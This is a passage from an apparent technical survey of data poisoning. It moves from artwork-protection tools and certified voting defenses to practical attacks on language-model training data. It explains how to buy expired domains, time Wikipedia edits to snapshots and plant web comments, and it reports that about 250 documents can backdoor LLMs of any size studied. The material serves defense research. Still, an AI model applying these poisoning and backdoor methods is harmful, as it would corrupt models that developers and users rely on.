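The Glaze team has contested such findings before. In 2023 other researchers published IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze's changes, and the team replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). According to Hönig and colleagues, the team objected that the evaluation used automatic scores instead of human judges and that the method did poorly on contemporary artists. Both objections were reasonable. The 2024 study addressed them by using human raters and including living artists, and still found that the main idea of IMPRESS was sound.

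Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their results before publication, and the Glaze team released version 2.1 to resist the attacks. The team also reported that adding noise and using DiffPure destroy information and degrade the pictures. *GLEAN* (2024), which recounts this reply, describes another removal method, trained on pictures protected by version 2.1, and reports results it calls promising. Version 2.1 can't protect copies that imitators downloaded earlier, so an artist whose best-known work went online with version 1.1.1 is in the same position as the Fawkes users who updated too late.

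Nightshade, a second tool from the Glaze team, is instead meant to damage large image generators whose developers take pictures without permission. An altered picture still appears to a person to match its caption, but a model represents it as something else, so a generator trained on enough of these pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word. The team suggests, for example, that Disney might use Nightshade on its pictures of Cinderella.

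*Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, presents it mainly as a deterrent. Developers often ignore requests to leave a website's pictures alone, because doing so has no consequences. If some of those pictures are poisoned, the developer must either risk a damaged model or check every picture in a collection of millions or billions. The paper adds that the tool still works as intended if the poisoning is detected, because a developer who throws out the altered pictures has done what the artist asked.

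That is a good answer to a filter, and it reverses the usual scoring of a defense: high recall suits the poisoner here. It fails if the developer can clean a picture and keep it. LightShed, a 2025 system, attempts exactly this. It converts a picture into a representation that suppresses the subject and emphasizes the regular patterns that protection tools leave behind. From this it estimates the alteration $\hat\delta$, which serves two purposes. Its strength indicates whether someone has treated the picture, and subtracting it gives a cleaned version,

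$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta.$$

By the end of 2025, researchers were using LightShed as a tool. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied it, with its original thresholds, to pictures treated with Glaze, Nightshade, or both in succession. Developers who have kept pictures that artists treated before then can now apply LightShed to them, and can apply later methods as they appear.

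An imperfect deterrent can still be useful, because its aim is to make taking pictures without permission more expensive. A company that collects a billion pictures would have to run a detector on all of them, keep it up to date as the tools change, and accept some mistakes. Tests of attack success don't measure whether that costs more than paying artists or respecting their requests. The deterrent does little for an artist worried about one determined imitator, however, because the imitator has only a couple of dozen pictures to clean and can do it with free software.

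## Majority-vote certificates and the most poison any learner can bear

Adversarial poison training withstood most of the attacks its designers could build, but somebody else may build a stronger one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a certified defense, whose guarantee holds against any attack within a stated budget. Without trying to detect poison, the developer trains many models on separate portions of the data, so that each poisoned sample can affect only one of them, and lets the models vote.

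### One sample, one vote

The developer chooses the number of portions, $k$, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a sample into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up each image's pixel values, divided by $k$ and used the remainder to assign the image to a portion. They trained one model on each portion. Each model votes on the class of a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering.

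The hash assigns each sample to a portion using only the sample itself, so an inserted sample joins one portion and leaves the other $k-1$ unchanged. If the developer instead assigned samples to portions in turn, one extra sample near the start would push every later sample into a different portion and could change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so that an unchanged portion always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the samples within each portion and fixed the random numbers that training uses. One inserted or deleted sample can then change at most one vote.

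If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, its certificate, meaning the number of insertions and deletions it is sure to survive, is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ equals 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For example, with 50,000 samples and $k = 250$, each model trains on about 200 samples. Suppose 150 models vote "dog", 60 vote "parrot" and 40 vote for other classes. One poisoned sample can at most turn a "dog" vote into a "parrot" vote, which cuts the lead of 90 by two. After 44 such changes "dog" still leads by 106 to 104, and the next change produces a tie. The prediction therefore stays "dog" after any 44 insertions, or 0.09% of the data, whichever class would win a tie.

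Altering a sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may join a different portion. The same vote is therefore certified against only 22 alterations. No certificate can exceed $k/2$, which is 125 here, and it reaches that limit only if all the models agree.

The proof assumes that a single bad sample among a model's 200 gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. The certificate therefore holds whatever the poison looks like, whether or not its label is correct, and however much the attacker knows, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing. The developer can calculate a certificate without clean data. If the models trained on poisoned data give "dog" a lead of 90, removing any 44 samples would leave the answer unchanged, and those could be the poisoned ones. Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 bound did need clean data, and it limited a model's average loss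 rather than protecting individual predictions.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Real votes are usually much closer than 150 to 60 because a model trained on a small part of the data makes many mistakes. Levine and Feizi reported the following results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
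|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 there is no such number, because the vote is wrong on more than half of the images before any attack.

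Raising $k$ increases the largest possible certificate but leaves each model with less training data. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 models lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the median certificate by 61 images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models lowered both figures. Even the best CIFAR-10 setting sacrifices too much accuracy for too little protection to suit most developers. An ordinary network classifies more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the developer loses over 20 points of accuracy for a median guarantee against nine poisoned images, or 0.018% of the training set. Researchers testing backdoors on the same dataset commonly insert 250 or 500 poisoned images.

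The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and the developer divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0% of test images correctly and had a median certificate of 392 changed labels. On the easier task of telling ones from sevens, a specialized version classified 95.5% correctly and guaranteed all of those answers against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. But these guarantees assume that nobody has tampered with the images, so they don't cover clean-label attacks, which alter images rather than labels.

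### Letting the models share samples

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained larger certificates by training several models on each sample. The developer splits the data into $kd$ small portions and trains $kd$ models, using each portion in $d$ of them. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and each sample still reaches $1/k$ of the models.

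This helps because the attacker can no longer pick off one vote at a time. In the original scheme, the attacker chooses a model that votes for the leading class and switches its vote to the runner-up, so every sample does the greatest possible damage. Here, a poisoned sample reaches a fixed group of $d$ models, and some of them may already vote for the runner-up. If a share $a_j$ of the models that use portion $j$ vote for the leader and a share $b_j$ vote for the runner-up, one sample in that portion can reduce the leader's margin, as a share of all votes, by at most

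$$\frac{1}{k}\,(1 + a_j - b_j).$$

The original scheme has to allow for each poisoned portion reducing the leader's margin by $2/k$. If 20 of 32 models vote for the leader and 8 for the runner-up, the reduction is at most $1.375/k$. The certificate assumes that the attacker poisons the most damaging portions first, so the benefit is small when many groups are unanimous.

On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, the share of test images guaranteed to be classified correctly despite 10 insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The largest gain on any dataset was 4.8 points, on traffic signs. This requires 1,600 models instead of 50, and every new input has to pass through all of them. At the minute and a half per model that Levine and Feizi reported, training them one after another would take about 40 hours instead of 75 minutes.

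These figures are calculated as if the attacker could use all the poison against each test image separately, which suits targeted attacks but is too pessimistic for indiscriminate ones. Suppose a model classifies two test images correctly, and one poisoned sample could change either answer but not both. Neither answer can be guaranteed, yet accuracy on the pair cannot fall below 50%. Wang and colleagues measured this gap for a single inserted or deleted sample, using the original scheme with 50 models on CIFAR-10. They could guarantee the answers to 67.9% of the images individually, while accuracy over the whole test set could not fall below 68.8%.

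### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Certificates this small might reflect a weakness of voting that a better defense could avoid. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that much of the limit comes from the task itself. Take one input $x_0$ with most likely label $y_0$, and let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which any reasonable learner predicts $y_0$ with some fixed probability. The conjecture states that for every training-set size $N$ and every learner, an attacker can push the chance of a correct prediction down to that of a random guess by changing, on average, at most

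$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)\cdot N$$

samples. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". With 50,000 samples and a prediction that takes 200 samples to learn, the lethal dose is therefore on the order of 250, but it could be several times larger or smaller. The attacker in the conjecture knows how the clean data are distributed and can both insert and remove samples.

Intuitively, if $N/n$ of the samples are poisoned, a random draw of $n$ samples contains about one poisoned sample on average, so even the smallest set from which a learner could learn the answer is likely to be contaminated.

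A more precise argument compares two possible worlds, with data distributions $U$ and $V$, in which $x_0$ has different correct labels. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between $U$ and $V$, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell the two worlds apart. They also prove that an attacker can turn $N$ samples from $U$ into a dataset that follows $V$ exactly by changing $\delta N$ of them on average. No defense can repair such a dataset, because it is an ordinary dataset from the other world. Khaddaj and colleagues made a similar argument about cats in hats, but did not quantify how much the attacker has to change.

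Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in two simple cases. In the first, which they call bijection uncovering, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into $k$ groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes about $k$ samples, and changing about $1/k$ of the data defeats any defense. In the second, instance memorization, $m$ different inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorize them. Learning one label then takes about $m$ samples, and changing about $1/m$ of the data defeats any defense.

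They also give a proof for classes that form round Gaussian clouds, but it looks incomplete. Let $\Delta$ measure how much closer $x_0$ lies to its own class center than to the next one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that a learner needs at least about $k/\Delta$ samples and that an attacker needs to change at most about $\Delta/k$ of the data. For these bounds to match as the conjecture requires, about $k/\Delta$ samples must also be enough to learn from, which they do not show. When $\Delta$ is small, distinguishing two overlapping clouds usually takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists rigorous proofs only for bijection uncovering and instance memorization. It adds that the conjecture may overestimate indiscriminate attacks, since poison that works on one input may do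 nothing to another.

### Why better learners make better defenses

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defense, provided the developer has the most data-efficient learner. Suppose a model trained on $n$ samples gives the correct label with probability $p_1$ and the most common wrong label with probability $p_2$. Splitting $N$ samples among $N/n$ such models gives a certificate of about

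$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2n}\cdot N.$$

In the dog and parrot example, $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.24$ and $n = 200$, which gives 45. As long as the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ doesn't shrink toward zero, the certificate grows in proportion to $N/n$, as the conjectured limit does. The certificate and the limit may differ by a large constant factor, so there is room for improvements like Finite Aggregation.

This suggests that developers can strengthen the defense without studying attacks, by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a stronger set of random changes to the training images. On CIFAR-10, models trained this way needed only half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the team could use twice as many models. This roughly doubled the amount of poison the vote could tolerate, with no loss of accuracy. On traffic signs, the models needed between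 a quarter and a third as much data, and the tolerated amount more than tripled. Augmentation helps here because each model can learn from fewer pictures, whereas it weakened clean-label poison by disrupting carefully calculated pixels.

### Rare facts and rare classes

The value of $n$ can vary widely within one dataset. Wang and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, an 8 or a 9, so they expect the tolerable amount of poison to differ between digits.

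The memorization case suggests that rare facts are especially vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose a fact appears in 10 of 50,000 samples and can't be inferred from the rest of the data. A learner needs about 5,000 samples to have a good chance of seeing it once, so $N/n$ is 10. The lethal dose is roughly the number of honest samples that contain the fact, so the attacker only has to outweigh those samples, not the whole dataset.

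Voting cannot get around this. With 250 models, at least 240 would get no samples about the fact and could only guess. For most models to have a chance of getting one, the developer could use no more than about ten, and ten models can never certify an answer against more than five insertions. Adding a million samples on other subjects would not help, because $n$ would grow with $N$. More honest samples about the fact would help, as would a learner that could work out the answer from related samples. The same reasoning applies to a class with only a few examples, such as a rare traffic sign.

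All this concerns the best possible defense. A model trained without such a defense may fail with much less poison, and in some pretraining experiments a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to cause failure at every model size tried.

### The older limit of Kearns and Li

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), had already asked how much corruption any learning algorithm can bear. In their model, each training example has a probability $\epsilon$ of being replaced by whatever an attacker likes. The attacker knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm and has unlimited computing power. The learner has to find a rule that misclassifies less than a share $\alpha$ of positive examples and less than a share $\alpha$ of negative ones, however the clean examples are distributed. For almost any class of rules, this is possible only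 if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

For 90% accuracy, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the corrupted share must stay below 9.1%. More data and more computation do not raise this limit.

The proof constructs two scenarios that produce the same training data. For example, suppose a spam filter must learn one of two rules. Under the first, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, and the second reverses this. The rules agree about all other mail, which makes up 90% of each class. The filter receives 110 messages labeled "spam": 90 obvious scams, 10 newsletters and 10 invoices. The attacker planted the invoices if the first rule is correct, or the newsletters if the second is. The attacker can arrange the messages labeled "legitimate" in the same way, so nothing in the training data favors either rule. A wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the real spam and 10% of the legitimate mail. The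 attacker supplied 10 of the 110 messages, which is the 9.1% in the formula.

In this example the attacker succeeds by matching the amount of honest evidence on the disputed point. The same is true of a rare fact under the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Evidence that appears in a share $\alpha$ of the data takes $n \approx 1/\alpha$ samples to find, so the conjectured dose, $N/n$, is about $\alpha N$. Kearns and Li's limit instead applies to a model's error over a whole class, so a developer who is content with 99% accuracy might tolerate nearly 1% poison. But an attacker who wants to change only one rare answer could succeed with far less and leave the overall accuracy intact.

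Rearranging the formula shows that $\alpha$ must be greater than $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, the same expression that Koh and colleagues gave for the damage to a learner that directly minimizes its mistakes. A practical learner may fall well short of this limit because it has limited computing time. Kearns and Li studied one simple class of rules, which require a particular combination of yes-or-no features. They proved that getting close to the limit with an efficient algorithm that outputs rules of the same kind is at least as hard as improving on the best known approximations for set cover, a standard hard problem.

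Learners that see only positive examples have a much lower limit. For the same class of rules with $n$ features, the limit is below $\alpha/(n-1)$. With 101 features and a permitted error $\alpha$ of 10%, even 0.1% corruption is too much.

Random errors are far easier for a learner to tolerate than errors an attacker chooses. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random at any rate below one half.

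The Kearns–Li limit applies to the worst distribution of clean data. A learner can do better when the classes are well separated, as Steinhardt and colleagues found with the handwritten ones and sevens when they gave their filter the true centroids.

### Certificates for generated text

Voting is harder to apply to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token affects all those that follow. If poison changes the third token, a guarantee for the fourth no longer holds, because it depends on the first three staying the same. The number of possible answers is also enormous, and most differences between them are harmless.

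Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore define two kinds of guarantee. Stability means no token in the answer can change. Validity means the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful answer. If someone asks how to clean a kitchen counter, changing the first word of the reply from "You" to "To" is harmless, but recommending a mix of bleach and ammonia is dangerous.

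Validity usually gives larger certificates. Suppose 20 models give four possible tokens 10, 6, 3 and 1 votes, and the token with one vote is harmful. Changing two votes could tie the top two tokens at 8, but the attacker has to change at least five to tie the harmful token with the leader. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number by assuming that the attacker always moves votes from whichever token is ahead to the harmful one.

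In their largest experiment, models learned to choose among 150 software tools in response to a user's request. The researchers divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, so each copy saw 100. They trained a small set of added parameters for each copy, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The median certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum for 500 models.

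The models could do this with 100 examples each because pretraining on language had made them data-efficient learners, the kind to use if the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds. Even so, the vote chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. When the vote is wrong, a large certificate guarantees only that poisoning would not change the choice.

Training and setting up the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. One model answered in 0.3 seconds, while running all 500 in turn on a single processor took 150 seconds. With enough hardware to run every model at once, an answer would take 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would stay the same. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

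Certificates were much smaller for models trained on human preferences, where pairs of better and worse answers teach the model to be helpful and harmless. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies of each of three models, which had 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the share of test prompts for which simple voting guaranteed the first token of the answer.

| Model | First token cannot change: 1 poisoned sample | First token cannot change: 9 samples | Harmful first token cannot appear: 1 sample | Harmful first token cannot appear: 9 samples |
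|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 38.6% |

On average, about the first six tokens were stable with one poisoned sample, and half a token or less with nine. With nine poisoned samples, adding a run-off election raised the share of prompts with a stable first token to between 42% and 62%. Twenty models can never certify an answer against more than ten poisoned samples, however large the dataset. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on examples is more secure than preference training, but their experiments don't support a fair comparison because they also differed in the task and used 500 models in one case and 20 in the other.

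The researchers obtained better figures by considering 100 prompts together, because an attacker who wants to corrupt all of them has to divide the same number of poisoned samples among them. Against nine poisoned samples, this collective certificate guaranteed for every model that more than 92% of the prompts would not produce a harmful first token. It offers little assurance against an attacker who targets one particular prompt, because that attacker can use all the poisoned samples on it.

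Voting on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens reduces the computation needed for a validity certificate about fivefold. The certificates were larger for later phrases than for earlier ones, which is surprising because errors should accumulate. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models tended to fall back on the same stock refusal. A model that refuses everything would have an excellent certificate but be useless, so developers also need to measure how helpful the answers are.

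They also tried a backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers. Voting still lowered the attack success rate in every case, in one from 48.9% to 5.7%. It isn't clear that the vote itself caused the drop. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each voting model for only 250, so the voting models may have learned the backdoor less well. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps would have helped to separate the two effects.

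### Threats outside a certificate

A certificate covers changes to a limited number of training samples. It doesn't cover attacks by someone who trains the model, edits its parameters or tampers with the program that counts the votes. It also doesn't protect against misleading inputs that work on a model trained on clean data, such as altered photographs or prompts that bypass a language model's safety training.

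*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that majority voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. But the certificate has to be calculated for the input that contains the trigger, so a high median certificate on ordinary photographs of stop signs gives no information about stop signs with a sticker. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still check the vote on each input as it arrives and distrust predictions with narrow margins. Ghitu and Wicker exclude triggered backdoors from their guarantees.

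The budget is measured in samples, which may not match the attacker's effort. One person with a website can supply thousands of pages, more than a certificate against 249 samples covers. A developer with reliable records of who contributed each sample could instead assign all of a contributor's samples to the same model. The budget would then be measured in dishonest contributors, although an attacker could get around this by opening many accounts.

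Guarantees for fine-tuning also assume that the pretrained model has not been poisoned. All 500 tool-choosing models started from the same copy of OLMo. If someone had planted a backdoor in OLMo's pretraining data, every model could have inherited it. They might then all vote for the attacker's answer and give it the largest possible certificate.

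## Poisoned web pages in language-model pretraining

To poison a pretrained model such as OLMo, an attacker must first get poisoned text into a dataset collected from millions of websites. Most poisoning research assumes the attacker has already done this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) measures how hard it is and describes two cheap ways to do it.

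### Files that change after a dataset is published

Publishers of large image datasets usually release a list instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each entry holds a web address and a caption, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. The files at those addresses can change after the list is published. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it and put new files at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads the images receive different files.

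At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled anywhere from about 0.01% of some newer datasets to at least 0.6% of a 2014 collection of celebrity faces. (The study's text gives slightly higher figures than its table.) Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

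The attacker can't edit the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match images with text. For each of ten target pictures, they swapped that picture in for 1,000 images whose captions named some other object. The swaps for each picture made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model mislabeled six of the ten pictures. In a similar test, they made an image generator's safety filter flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as obscene.

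The researchers also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and monitored requests to them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. They then searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, a possible sign of a real attack. The only one they found belonged to a domain reseller and showed an advertisement.

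### What an integrity hash stops

The publisher can stop split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash of every image to the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. The download program discards any file whose hash doesn't match, so it rejects every changed image, regardless of what the poison looks like or how much the attacker knows.

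Checking hashes also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, with the versions online in 2023. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites resize, crop and re-encode images, which changes their hashes. The check would catch every poisoned image, but if none of the other 1.8 million changes was an attack, its false positive rate would be 62%. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

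Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the researchers added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download program. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional. Three large datasets that came out after the study first appeared had none. The study's reviewers objected that the attack exposes no fundamental flaw, since it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. They also said that publishers have a reason to leave it out, because a developer who enforces the check on Conceptual Captions loses about two thirds of the data.

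### Edits timed to a snapshot

Many language-model developers train on Wikipedia, which asks them to download its periodic snapshots instead of collecting pages from the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one shortly before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without editing any articles, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They expect a real attacker would succeed with far fewer, because Wikipedia limits editing and blocks accounts. Their estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from about 1% to 25%.

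A hash can't help here, because the poison is already in the official copy. Wikipedia could instead copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from an attacker who gets only one try at each. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot to a fifth. Both measures assume somebody notices the edit, but an attacker can write one that looks reasonable.

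Poisoning is harder to defend against in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many pretraining datasets. The archive has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors who review changes. Pages also often change for legitimate reasons. If a page was already poisoned when the archive first copied it, a hash taken then would only show that the poisoned text hasn't changed since.

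### How much poison gets through ordinary filters

An attacker can add text to someone else's website by posting comments under its articles. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of Common Crawl pages, then ran the pages through the public filters that OLMo's developers use.

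Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts the main text of a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters, which check such things as length, repetition, language and quality, then passed 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to OLMo's dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, which automated posting makes feasible.

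The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments. They score whole pages, and the planted comments average fewer than 40 words, so they hardly change the score. For the same reason, an attacker gains little by adapting to the filters. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the share of poisoned pages that passed didn't rise significantly.

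The estimate of 0.13% is probably too high for an anonymous attacker. In a separate count of commenting systems, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and some sites block automated posts in ways that can't be detected from a saved page. The figure is also a percentage of documents, and since a comment is usually a small part of a page, the poison would make up a much smaller share of the text.

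### A near-constant number of documents

A few hundred documents would be a negligible share of any large pretraining dataset. Researchers had assumed in earlier experiments that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, so the number of poisoned documents would have to grow with the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 language models from scratch.

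The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

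Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. This more than 20-fold difference in share had little effect on the result.

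One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the larger amount of clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share when the team kept the model size fixed and changed only the amount of clean data. A made-up trigger also helps the attacker because it never occurs in clean text, so the poison has no clean samples to outweigh. This makes it an extreme case of the rare facts discussed under the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

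Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Putting many poisoned samples in the same training step made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

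Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor, but slowly. In one run, the model trained on only five batches of poison near the end of a schedule of 143,000 batches. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training. The speed also depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data, but the team had too few cases to find a rule.

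### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on data that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. They mixed the poison with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean samples. For $\beta$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$, the formula they fitted to the success rate was

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

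By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned samples to succeed 50% of the time with a dataset of 1,000 samples, and about 20 with a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit as well, so these figures only illustrate how little the number of poisoned samples needed depends on the dataset's size. They found similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

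The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of 16. The order of the data matters too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean samples afterward brought the attack's success rate close to zero. But developers shuffle their training samples, so the poison will usually be spread through the data unless the attacker can choose where it goes.

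Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a few simple behaviors and that a more complex one might need more poison. Success with Phantom Transfer, an attack on instruction-tuning data, depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a small simulation, they trained models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. But this training taught the exact opposite of the backdoor's behavior, and a developer could do that only for behaviors that someone had thought to train against.

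### What this asks of a filter

These results make it possible to calculate how good a filter has to be. Suppose that 100 poisoned documents do no harm and an attacker gets $P$ into the dataset. A filter with recall $r$ leaves $(1-r)P$ of them, so it needs

$$r \;\ge\; 1-\frac{100}{P}.$$

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
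| 100,000 | 99.9% |

A mediocre filter would be enough to stop the smallest attack that worked. But the attacker can plant more poisoned documents, and every tenfold increase requires the developer to cut the share that the filter misses by a factor of ten. Because an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the dataset, a larger dataset doesn't allow the filter to miss more of them, and it gives the attacker more pages to poison.

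The calculation depends on several assumptions. The figure of 100 comes from one gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the safe number could be higher or lower for another behavior. The formula also gives only an average, so a filter with 99% recall, which leaves about 100 of 10,000 poisoned documents on average, will leave more than 100 nearly half the time. The most doubtful assumption is that the filter misses poisoned documents at random, because an adaptive attacker would plant only documents that pass it.

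At this scale, even a low false-positive rate would remove many clean pages. If an average page has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in these experiments held about 260 million pages. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of them would discard 2.6 million clean pages. If the attacker had planted 1,000 documents and the filter caught 900, it would remove almost 2,900 clean pages for each poisoned one. A person checking one flagged page a minute would need more than 20 years of full-time work to check them all. Losing a random 1% of the data would probably do the model little harm. But a filter for suspicious text would mostly remove unusual pages, such as computer logs or text in rare languages, and the model may have few other examples of these.

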